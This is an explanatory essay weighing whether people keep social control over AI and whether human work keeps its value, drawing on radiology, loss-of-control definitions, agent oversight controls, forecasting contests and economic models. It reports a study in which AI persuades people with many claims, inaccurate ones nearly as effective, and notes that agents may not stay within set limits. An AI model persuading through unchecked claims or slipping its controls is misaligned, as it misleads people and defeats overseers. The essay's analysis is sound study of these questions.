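# Whether Human Choice Keeps AI Under Social Control, and Whether Claims of Human Obsolescence Are Overstated

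## What it means for people to control AI or to be replaced by it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed human judgment, such as reading an X-ray or answering a customer's complaint. Its spread has set off public arguments about whether people will keep control over what AI does, and whether employers will still have a reason to pay people once machines can do the same work. People who think the fear of machines replacing humanity is exaggerated tend to answer both questions by saying that AI is a tool and people decide where to use it.

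According to Axios' *In the AI revolution, humans make all the key choices*, people will choose where to allow AI and where to bar it, and their decisions will matter more as the technology advances. The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, made a similar point more sharply in reply to Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Tegmark had asked what will happen once machines outsmart people at all tasks, and the group answered that "humans, not AI, are the ones who decide what tasks AI performs." Even if that is true, it is unclear how many tasks people would still give to other people.

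People can control AI and still use it to replace other people, such as radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, telling a business forum that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulations changed. If he did, people would have made every decision, and the radiologists would still have lost their work.

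Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, repeats his prediction in Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* that AI will not replace radiologists but that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't. This is reassuring about jobs but less so about choice, because it implies that a radiologist who would rather work without AI cannot expect to keep working.

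### From what AI can do to what it replaces

Much of the confusion comes from treating the several stages between a laboratory result and a lost job as one. The first stage is capability, which is what an AI system can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives the example of CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists.

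A person or organisation deploys a system when they decide to use it for a real purpose, as a hospital does when it starts running its patients' scans through one. Permission to deploy a system is separate from that decision. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* counts 1,041 radiology products among the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, but approval does not oblige any hospital to buy them. Katz asserts a capability and complains of a barrier to deployment. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes the capability, arguing that AI is not ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale.

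Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through an economy or society. AuntMinnie reports that roughly half of US radiologists use AI "in some capacity," a phrase that covers uses from drafting reports to moving urgent scans up the queue.

An AI system can replace people, by doing work that an employer paid or would have paid a person to do, or augment them, by helping with work they still do. The same product can do both. *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*, in The ASCO Post, describes a large Swedish trial of breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but in the trial, software determined whether a scan needed one reading or two. When it assigned only one, it replaced a reading that a clinic would otherwise have paid for. The software also augmented the radiologists' work by highlighting suspicious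 areas for them to examine. Their reading workload fell by 44 percent, and they found 29 percent more cancers with no rise in false alarms.

HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) describes a trial of 105,934 women, which is large enough to take seriously. It reports that the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The published paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), concludes that health services may consider adopting the method. The researchers showed what AI could do in screening but left the decision to use it to others. They did not measure employment, and a clinic could use the hours it saves either to cut staff or to work through its backlog.

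A job also usually involves more than one task. Gans, an economist, points out that diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and that the rest goes on work such as supervising examinations and talking to the doctors who ordered them. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Knowable Magazine concedes that he was largely right about what the technology would be able to do, but it did not replace radiologists. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, and CNN cites an official projection that US employment in radiology will grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

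Radiology is a good example for distinguishing the terms, but it is a weak guide to what will happen to other workers, such as translators. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* points out that some malpractice insurance policies exclude every error that AI causes. Few occupations have that sort of protection from automation.

Human obsolescence is the condition in which human work in general has little or no economic value. Headlines also use the word for the end of one occupation, which is a much smaller change. If every hospital dismissed its radiologists tomorrow and they found other paid work, human work would not be obsolete.

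### What social control consists of

Social control is a society's ability to decide what people may use AI for, enforce that decision and change it later. A society can have one of these abilities without the others.

Suppose a health ministry wants a radiologist to look at every mammogram. The ministry must be able to choose that rule before the matter is settled, and clinics must then follow it in substance. Nina Kottler, a radiology executive whom Knowable Magazine interviewed, describes how the second step can fail. A radiologist accepts the software's answer 99 times out of 100, although the software is right only 95 times, and so approves at least four mistakes. A radiologist still looks at every scan, as the ministry wanted, but the software's answer in effect determines the result.

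The ability to reverse a choice is the easiest to overlook, because nobody needs it until something has gone wrong. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Klarna, a payments company, brought in an AI system that it said did the work of 700 customer-service agents. Service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna could do this because there were people to hire. A health service that had let software read scans alone for twenty years, and had stopped training radiologists, would find it much harder to reverse its choice, even though it would have the same legal right to do so.

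### Control as setting and reaching goals

Most definitions of "loss of control" concern control over the AI system itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces two official ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* describes AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collects several more definitions, some of which refer to oversight instead of control.

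Chin and colleagues object that this literature seldom explains what control is. They define being in control as being able to set "plausibly attainable goals" whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and nobody can control winning the lottery without cheating. A person, a company or a whole society can set the goal and pursue it through what the paper calls a system, which can be any mixture of people, rules and machines.

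Control requires four things. First, whoever is in control must be able to set goals and replace those that fail. Second, there must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Chin and colleagues give the ozone layer as an example at the scale of humanity. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the bans took effect and the layer began to recover. Third, the system needs enough capacity to handle the range of conditions it faces, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter but fails in a blizzard lacks it. Fourth, the parts of the system must work toward roughly the same goals. A delivery company, for instance, needs drivers who want the parcels to arrive.

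The paper also expresses this as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which returns "yes" if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* for pursuing it can reliably reach it. A person or group is in control of a goal *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" for at least one system *s* available to them. The same people can therefore be in control of one goal and not of another, even when one is a step towards the other.

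The three abilities that make up social control fit this scheme fairly well. Choosing a use for AI is setting a goal, and reversing the choice is resetting it. Carrying out the choice depends on the loop, the capacity and the alignment of the parts. Under this scheme, people can also lose control without any machine gaining it, a possibility the official definitions miss. When litigants swamp a court with AI-generated fake evidence, the court is less able to do justice, even though no AI system has taken charge of anything. Conversely, a society might keep control of what it cares about without directing each AI system.

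The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Under it, a drunk driver and a deadlocked parliament have both lost control, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control to AI, as they define it, has existed for a long time. They also leave "plausible" and "reliable" to context, so two observers can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether control has been lost. The official definitions are better at identifying a catastrophe. But applying the broader one requires specifying who is in control and at what level, which slogans about "humans" being in control leave out. In the paper's delivery company, management sets the routes and the drivers decide how to drive them, so both have some control, but over very different things.

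### Four combinations of work and control

Work and control can each survive or fail, which makes four combinations. The cases in the table are illustrations, not forecasts.

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Human work keeps its value** | Radiologists are in demand, and health authorities decide which scans software may read and can withdraw the permission | Delivery drivers have steady jobs, but software sets their routes and hours and they have no say in how it does so |
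| **Human work loses its value** | Owners of AI companies live well on their returns without working, and direct what the systems do | Citizens have no labour that anyone needs and little influence over the firms and governments that run on AI |

The owners' case follows from Chin and colleagues' remark that greater wealth widens the range of goals a person can plausibly pursue. An owner whose income came from AI could sell no labour and still have more control than before. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, warns of the outcome in the bottom right-hand cell, in which people gradually lose influence over the main systems of society without any hostile machine or sudden breakthrough.

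People in one country could be spread across all four cells. If a few thousand owners were in the bottom left cell and everyone else was in the bottom right, it would be true that "humans decide what AI does", but that would reassure very few people. The everyday argument requires people in general to be in the top left cell, where they control AI and are not replaced by it. Proof that they keep control would rule out the right-hand column but not the bottom row, so each claim needs its own evidence.

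### The positions and the questions that divide them

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices do. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism, though some defend a version in which economic and military competition leaves societies few choices.

Four positions recur in the debate about AI. The choice view is that people and institutions decide what AI does and can continue to do so. The continued-work view is that human work will keep its value no matter how capable AI becomes. The erosion view is that people can lose control through many separate decisions to hand work and judgment to AI. The inevitability view is that full automation will come regardless of what particular people choose.

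The everyday argument joins the choice view to the continued-work view, but a person can hold either and reject the other. Six questions divide the positions:

1. Is AI replacing people where it can do their work? The continued-work view leads one to expect a lasting gap between capability and replacement, and the inevitability view a gap that closes.
2. Can companies and governments hold back when their rivals do not? If restraint only loses them business or power, the ability to choose is worth little.
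3. Have societies refused, limited or reversed technologies before? Each real case counts against strict determinism, though some technologies may be much easier to give up than others.
4. Do the people who supervise AI systems make the decisions, or do they sign what the software proposes?
5. Do AI systems stay within the limits people set? The choice view assumes that they do, or that people can correct them when they don't.
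6. Who makes the choices about AI, and how much say does anyone else have?

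## The case that people decide what AI does

The claim that people decide what AI does is usually made as a retort. Milton Mueller, who wrote the Internet Governance Project's reply to Tegmark, supports his one-line answer by arguing that machines have no values, so people have to tell them what to value and how much. He accepts that some weapons now find and attack targets without an operator, as drones did in Libya's civil war in 2020, but he holds the people who programmed and launched them responsible for the killing.

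Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made the same argument in a 2023 essay, describing AI as code that people build, own and control. The Federalist's *AI Won't Destroy Your Life* (2026) grants that AI could put millions out of work, but draws on the philosophy of mind to argue that it is still up to people to decide what to do with AI, because they have feelings and judgment, while computers have neither and shuffle symbols without understanding them.

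An argument about whether AI has a mind doesn't settle whether people can control it. A wildfire understands nothing, and fire crews still lose control of wildfires every summer.

Mueller's full account is more careful than his slogan. He distinguishes three kinds of control. The first is the control a person or machine has over its own actions. The second is the control that markets, laws and bureaucracies exert over everyone, though no one person directs it. The third is public policy, in which a society steps in to change results it dislikes. He thinks policy is a weak instrument because policymakers know too little and have interests of their own. If he is right, people could decide on every use of AI without anyone having decided on the overall result.

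### Four speeds

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for the choice view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They still consider AI a major technology, in the same class as electricity and the internet. They reject technological determinism. They say they are describing what they think is the median outcome, and that they could be wrong.

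The argument begins with the speed of "AI progress", a term people tend to use for four processes that Narayanan and Kapoor separate. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Product development, which they call innovation, turns a method into something a customer can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the product. Diffusion comes last, and it can require firms to reorganise and laws and habits to change. A new method can arrive suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to take decades because they depend on how fast organisations change.

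Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electrification. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners gained little when they first replaced the engine with an electric one and changed nothing else. Electricity let them send power wherever they needed it, but they benefited from this only after they redesigned their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Drawing on Paul David, Narayanan and Kapoor put the delay at nearly forty years from Edison's first central generating station.

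Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow AI adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already caught. Narayanan and Kapoor say such errors are hard to find in complex models. They had earlier catalogued about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques.

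The sepsis tool is awkward evidence for caution, however, because hospitals were already using it when its faults came to light.

Narayanan returned to the gap between tests and real use in a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His team measured the reliability of models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent with 70 percent accuracy might succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks every time, in which case a firm can give it those tasks and handle the rest itself. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, in which case a firm can't safely trust it with anything important unsupervised. According to Narayanan, none of the standard tests his team examined could distinguish between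 these two agents.

The slowness of AI's effects on society matters to the view that people decide what AI does, because it gives them time and places to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, summarize their thesis as a long chain of causes between a new capability and its effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when someone deploys AI, so a hospital, a regulator or a legislature can act at many points without controlling what happens in the laboratory.

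We can learn a lot about institutions from how slowly they adopt a technology, but not much about whether they could have refused it. Factory owners took forty years to adopt electricity, but in the end hardly any of them kept the steam engine. Similarly, a society could have decades to adapt to AI and still have little choice about where it ended up.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. They are concerned about power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. A model that can work out how to move money between accounts has a capability, and it gains power over the money when somebody gives it the password.

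The fear is that as AI becomes more capable it will gain more power, and that people will lose control as a result. Researchers who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to assume that very capable systems will get power one way or another. They therefore concentrate on alignment, the effort to make a system act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor want to intervene earlier, by keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

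They distrust alignment as a main defence because harm often depends on facts that a model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or from a fraudster seeking an employee's password, so developers can't train the model to refuse the fraudster without also blocking the marketing department. An email filter catches the fraud later, and it works just as well on messages that people wrote.

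A further reason is that Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to outclass people who have AI to help them. Humans have always extended their abilities with tools, and they see AI as another tool. They make an exception for tasks that depend on extreme speed, such as chess, where they admit that a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine. But they say that most work doesn't depend on such speed, and that where it does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and people supervise the whole.

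This comparison is flawed because it credits every improvement in AI to the human side. For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a strong chess player working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the programs improved until the player had nothing to add. Speed can't explain every such case, since AI also overtook human methods at predicting the shapes of proteins, a task that doesn't depend on quick reactions.

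In his keynote, Narayanan frames the point as a race between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone. He thinks people can win if they don't let systems act alone in ways that threaten human control. This version is more defensible, but it makes control depend on restraint, which people may or may not show.

### Between full delegation and approval of every action

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to order its drugs. It could trust the agent completely or have a pharmacist approve each order. Narayanan and Kapoor think the second arrangement rarely lasts. Checking every order takes most of the time the agent saves, so either the pharmacist starts approving orders without reading them or the hospital loses out to one with fewer checks.

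Between these extremes they list a wide range of controls, most of which engineers and computer security specialists have used for years. In the hospital they might look like this:

- Auditors test the agent before the hospital starts to use it, and again at intervals.
- Monitoring software compares each order with the usual pattern and alerts a pharmacist when something looks wrong.
- A fail-safe returns the system to a safe state if it malfunctions, for example by repeating last week's standard order.
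- A circuit breaker halts all ordering once spending passes a fixed limit.
- Under the principle of least privilege, the agent has access to the drug catalogue and the ordering system but not to payroll or patients' letters.
- Staff can cancel any order for a day after the agent places it.
- The agent hands a decision to a person when its uncertainty or the risk is high.
- A simpler and more dependable program checks the work of the more capable one.

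These controls are appealing because nobody has to work out how to give a machine human values before using it. A hospital could have most of them in place within a year or so. They do assume that the agent will stay inside the limits, an assumption that the incidents of 2026 tested. The two authors published a revision of their argument that September.

They expect companies to want such controls anyway, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense," and they think regulation should fill the gaps. As evidence, they cite the safety records of older industries and of self-driving cars.

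The claim is plausible where a company suffers from its own mistakes. A hospital that orders the wrong drugs will soon find out. The claim is much weaker where the harm falls on other people or nobody can trace it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that social media companies arguably neglected safety in the software that chooses what users see, that competition from TikTok made this worse, and that market forces were arguably not enough to prevent it. Their account of the human in the loop also supports this, since in it a careful hospital loses to a less careful one. The claim is also weaker for rare, serious errors than for frequent ones, because a system that goes badly wrong once in ten years could make excellent business sense until it does.

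### Where the argument stops

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Their analysis, the most developed version of the view that people decide what AI does, therefore does not cover Mueller's hardest case, the drone that attacks without an operator.

The other limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan was more guarded in his 2026 keynote, where he called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones. He said recursive self-improvement could cause such a discontinuity.

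He takes the possibility of an AI system designing its own successor seriously, but says he isn't losing sleep over it. Such a system would still run into obstacles outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials for new medicines, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate developments, none of which guarantees another. This is a good answer to anyone who expects mass unemployment within months of a breakthrough, but a weaker one to concerns about control, because a system could break into a computer network without facing such delays. Companies already use AI for a share of their AI research, so self-improving AI may not stay hypothetical for long.

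### The forecasting prediction

The essay mostly looks decades ahead, but it makes two predictions that people can check sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that so much depends on chance in both fields that skilled people are already close to the best that anyone could do. The predictions matter to the case for control because people would find it harder to supervise a system that could foresee events better than they could or persuade them to act against their own interests.

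On 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal online forecasting contest. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, how far a hantavirus outbreak would spread and what a barrel of Brent crude would cost. Entrants earned points for how close their forecasts were to the right answer and how long they stayed close. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

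The result is impressive but doesn't quite meet the terms of the prediction. Only some of the questions were geopolitical, none concerned events more than about four months away, and the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies, describes recent tournament successes as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions."

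Metaculus has also compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of bots, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the bots trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 8.9 in the fourth, a gap small enough to be chance. They trailed by 17.7 and 20.0 points in the first two quarters of 2025. The professionals won again in the tournament that ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* (2026).

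In July 2026 a third comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so improving models are being compared with a fixed human result.

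As worded, the prediction has not been disproved, because nobody has shown that AI clearly outperforms a trained team on geopolitical questions. If skilled humans are already near the limit of possible accuracy, AI would match them and then stop improving. Results from the next year or two should show whether this happens. If AI becomes much more accurate than trained teams, the limit applied only to humans.

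Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI lagged significantly on one type of question, the conditional kind, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A government choosing between policies needs answers to such questions more than it needs a forecast of the price of oil.

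### The persuasion prediction

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. They then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared the change with that of a control group who had chatted about a neutral topic.

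| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. The researchers then gave 43 of them another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

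The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and pace. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to do it, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims seems to have mattered more than their accuracy, because inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

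In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

None of this meets the exact terms of the prediction. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and plenty of people give to charity without persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to an earlier test in which participants could give away a £20 bonus. For a proper test, researchers would have to persuade people to do themselves real harm, and few ethics committees would approve that. The prediction may therefore remain unrefuted mainly because nobody can run the experiment.

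The reasoning behind it has held up less well. An AI beat world champions at persuasion by a wide margin, which should not have happened if skilled humans were already close to the limit. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how fast it can deliver information, but Narayanan and Kapoor expected human slowness to matter in only a few tasks. Forecasting may be another of those tasks. *Telling the Future* attributes the machines' main advantage to doing in half an hour the research that would take a person a week.

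Five to ten months later, however, the AI's influence on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither had any measurable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were also paid to have a long text conversation with a stranger, which isn't how most people form their political views. But they could barely tell which partners had made false claims. This finding is more worrying for the control of AI, because someone who supervises an AI system by reading its explanations may have the same difficulty.

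### Misuse and the limits of slow diffusion

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about jobs, but he is more worried than they are about AI's dangers. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because new capabilities emerge that even its developers didn't foresee, and that this could justify a government stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

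Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged an important limit to their own argument in their reply, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (May 2026). Slow diffusion protects workers because employers have to reorganise before they can replace anyone, but it doesn't protect against attackers, who can use a new capability on the day it becomes available. For misuse, they say, the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well a society can withstand the attacks that succeed.

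They still oppose what they call extraordinary intervention. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it targets harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They mainly object to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. This was at least partly workable for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. To enforce a ban, a government might have to license every release and decide what researchers could publish.

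They recommend resilience instead, which means making society better at absorbing harm wherever it comes from. Governments could pay for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Computer security offers some support for this approach, since defenders adopted automatic tools for finding flaws and ended up more secure. But the authors admit that the early years of internet attacks were painful, and that the transition to AI won't be smooth by default. An engineered disease might also leave less room to learn from mistakes than a computer worm, whose damage engineers can repair, so DNA screening would have to work before the first attack.

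Their proposal also needs a capable government. Resilience requires legislators to fund it and many agencies to cooperate for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan say the US federal government is bad at this. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing. If that doesn't change, they expect governments to resort to emergency restrictions that cost more and work less well.

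## The case that human work will keep its value

People could keep full control of AI and still find that nobody wants to pay them. Those who think this won't happen are mostly economists, and their arguments are about scarcity. People earn money from things that others want and can't easily get more of, so whether people still get paid depends on what will still be scarce once machines do most of the work.

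### The hour that software can't save

Suppose a consultant spends nine hours researching and writing each report and one hour discussing it with the client. If software does the research and writing instantly, she can finish ten reports in the time one used to take. Better software can't raise that number, because each report still needs an hour of her time. If the software is only ten times faster than she was, she finishes about five. In general, if software does a share *a* of a job instantly and the rest takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *a*). That is ten for a job that is 90 percent automated and a hundred for one that is 99 percent automated.

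The client meeting used to be a tenth of her job, and now it is the only thing that limits her output. Economists call such a task a bottleneck or a weak link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that computers can invert matrices, a standard calculation, very quickly, but people must still decide which ones to invert. He expects faster growth only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

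This helps consultants only if clients want many more reports. If clients want only twice as many, one consultant in five can write them all. The consultant must also be hard to replace. If anyone could run the meeting, running it would pay badly even though every report depended on it.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can perform every task people can. They treat work as a very large number of small tasks and write total output as

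*Y* = *A* [ ∫ *y*(*i*)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(*i*) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y* is output, and *A* is the economy's general productivity. Each task has a complexity *i*, which Korinek and Suh suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs to do it. The amount of that task that people and machines do is *y*(*i*), and Φ(*i*) is the share of tasks with complexity *i* or less. The integral adds up every task's contribution.

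The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, it can't, which gives the consultant's tenfold limit. Korinek and Suh assume that σ is below 1 and set it at 0.5 in their simulations. At that value, in an economy with two equally important tasks, output would only double if machines did an unlimited amount of one while humans did a fixed amount of the other. If σ were 1 or more, output could grow without limit even if the human task stayed fixed.

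### Cheap output and scarce people

When machines get better at a task, its price falls, and people may end up spending less on it in total. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5 and a task's price falls to a hundredth of its old level, people use ten times as much of it but spend only a tenth as much on it, compared with tasks whose prices haven't changed. Spending shifts to the tasks machines can't do. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary study of the American economy, estimates that machines' productivity at individual tasks has historically grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's.

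In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that the same forces that moved 40 percent of American workers off farms and into factories and offices will move workers out of whatever AI makes cheap.

But the money could go to the owners of land or minerals instead of workers, since machines can't make more of those either. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, the owners of a resource in fixed supply receive a tenth of all income. Wages peak after about ten years and then fall, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do.

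Imas expects workers to move into the relational sector, which he defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as the goods and services for which a human's involvement is part of the value. MIT FutureTech's version of *What will be scarce?* gives the example of Starbucks, which tried running its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay. Only the notes need a barista, which weakens the example as evidence that customers want human service.

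The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that the preference for human work would survive much better machines. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system could perfectly reproduce the best therapists in the world, draw on thorough knowledge of the patient and be available at any hour. His argument is persuasive for therapy and medicine, where people mostly want to get better, but less so for a concert or a dinner with a good host, where the performer or host is part of what people pay for. Restrepo accepts that people may keep work of the latter kind.

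Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which a society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. In their model, enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation became possible. But a society might find it hard to justify keeping human judges if AI judges were demonstrably fairer. Customers can also pay extra for a human only if they can tell humans from machines.

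### Comparative advantage

The most ambitious argument is meant to hold even if AI becomes better than people at everything. The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted in 2026) that people could still have well-paid jobs, often doing much the same work as today. He relies on comparative advantage, a concept economists first used to explain trade between countries. An investor who types faster than his secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time he could spend making deals.

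Smith imagines that a certain amount of computing power can provide a one-hour medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the same computing power could do electrical engineering worth $2,000, using it for the appointment would give up $1,000 of value. The AI system should therefore do the engineering and the doctor should see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine. An article on Econlib makes a similar argument about radiologists. The computing power that an AI system would need to weigh a patient's circumstances could instead read thousands of other scans.

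The argument depends on a shortage that affects AI but not people. Smith thinks computing power is such a shortage because people can work without it. But people and data centres both need land and energy, so he takes the example of horses seriously. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived because the land and human effort they required became more valuable elsewhere. In his 2026 introduction, Smith suggests legal limits to stop AI from consuming too much of the land and energy that people need. His case for human work therefore depends partly on governments' ability to restrain AI.

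A critic replies in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the theory rests on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is powerful enough. One of these is probably that the size of the workforce is fixed. The investor can't make copies of himself to do the typing, but a company with enough chips can run more copies of an AI system.

### What an hour of AI costs

Comparative advantage gives people something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee them a good wage. If an AI system can do an hour's worth of a paralegal's work for $2 of computing, no firm has a reason to pay a paralegal more than $2 for it. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, writes this ceiling as

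*W* ≤ λ × *k* × *r*

where *W* is the human hourly wage, *r* is the hourly rent of a computer chip and *k* is the number of chip-hours an AI system needs for an hour's work. The symbol λ is the person's productivity relative to the AI's, so it equals 1 if they do the same amount in an hour and 2 if the person does twice as much.

Zhu assumes that an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, rents for $2 an hour at 2024–2025 prices. If the AI needs one chip-hour and is as productive as the person, the ceiling is $2. Across Zhu's examples, the ceiling ranges from 5 cents, for simple tasks that a small model does twice as well as the person, to $10, where the person is twice as productive as the AI and chips cost $5 an hour. Better software lowers *k*, which lowers the ceiling.

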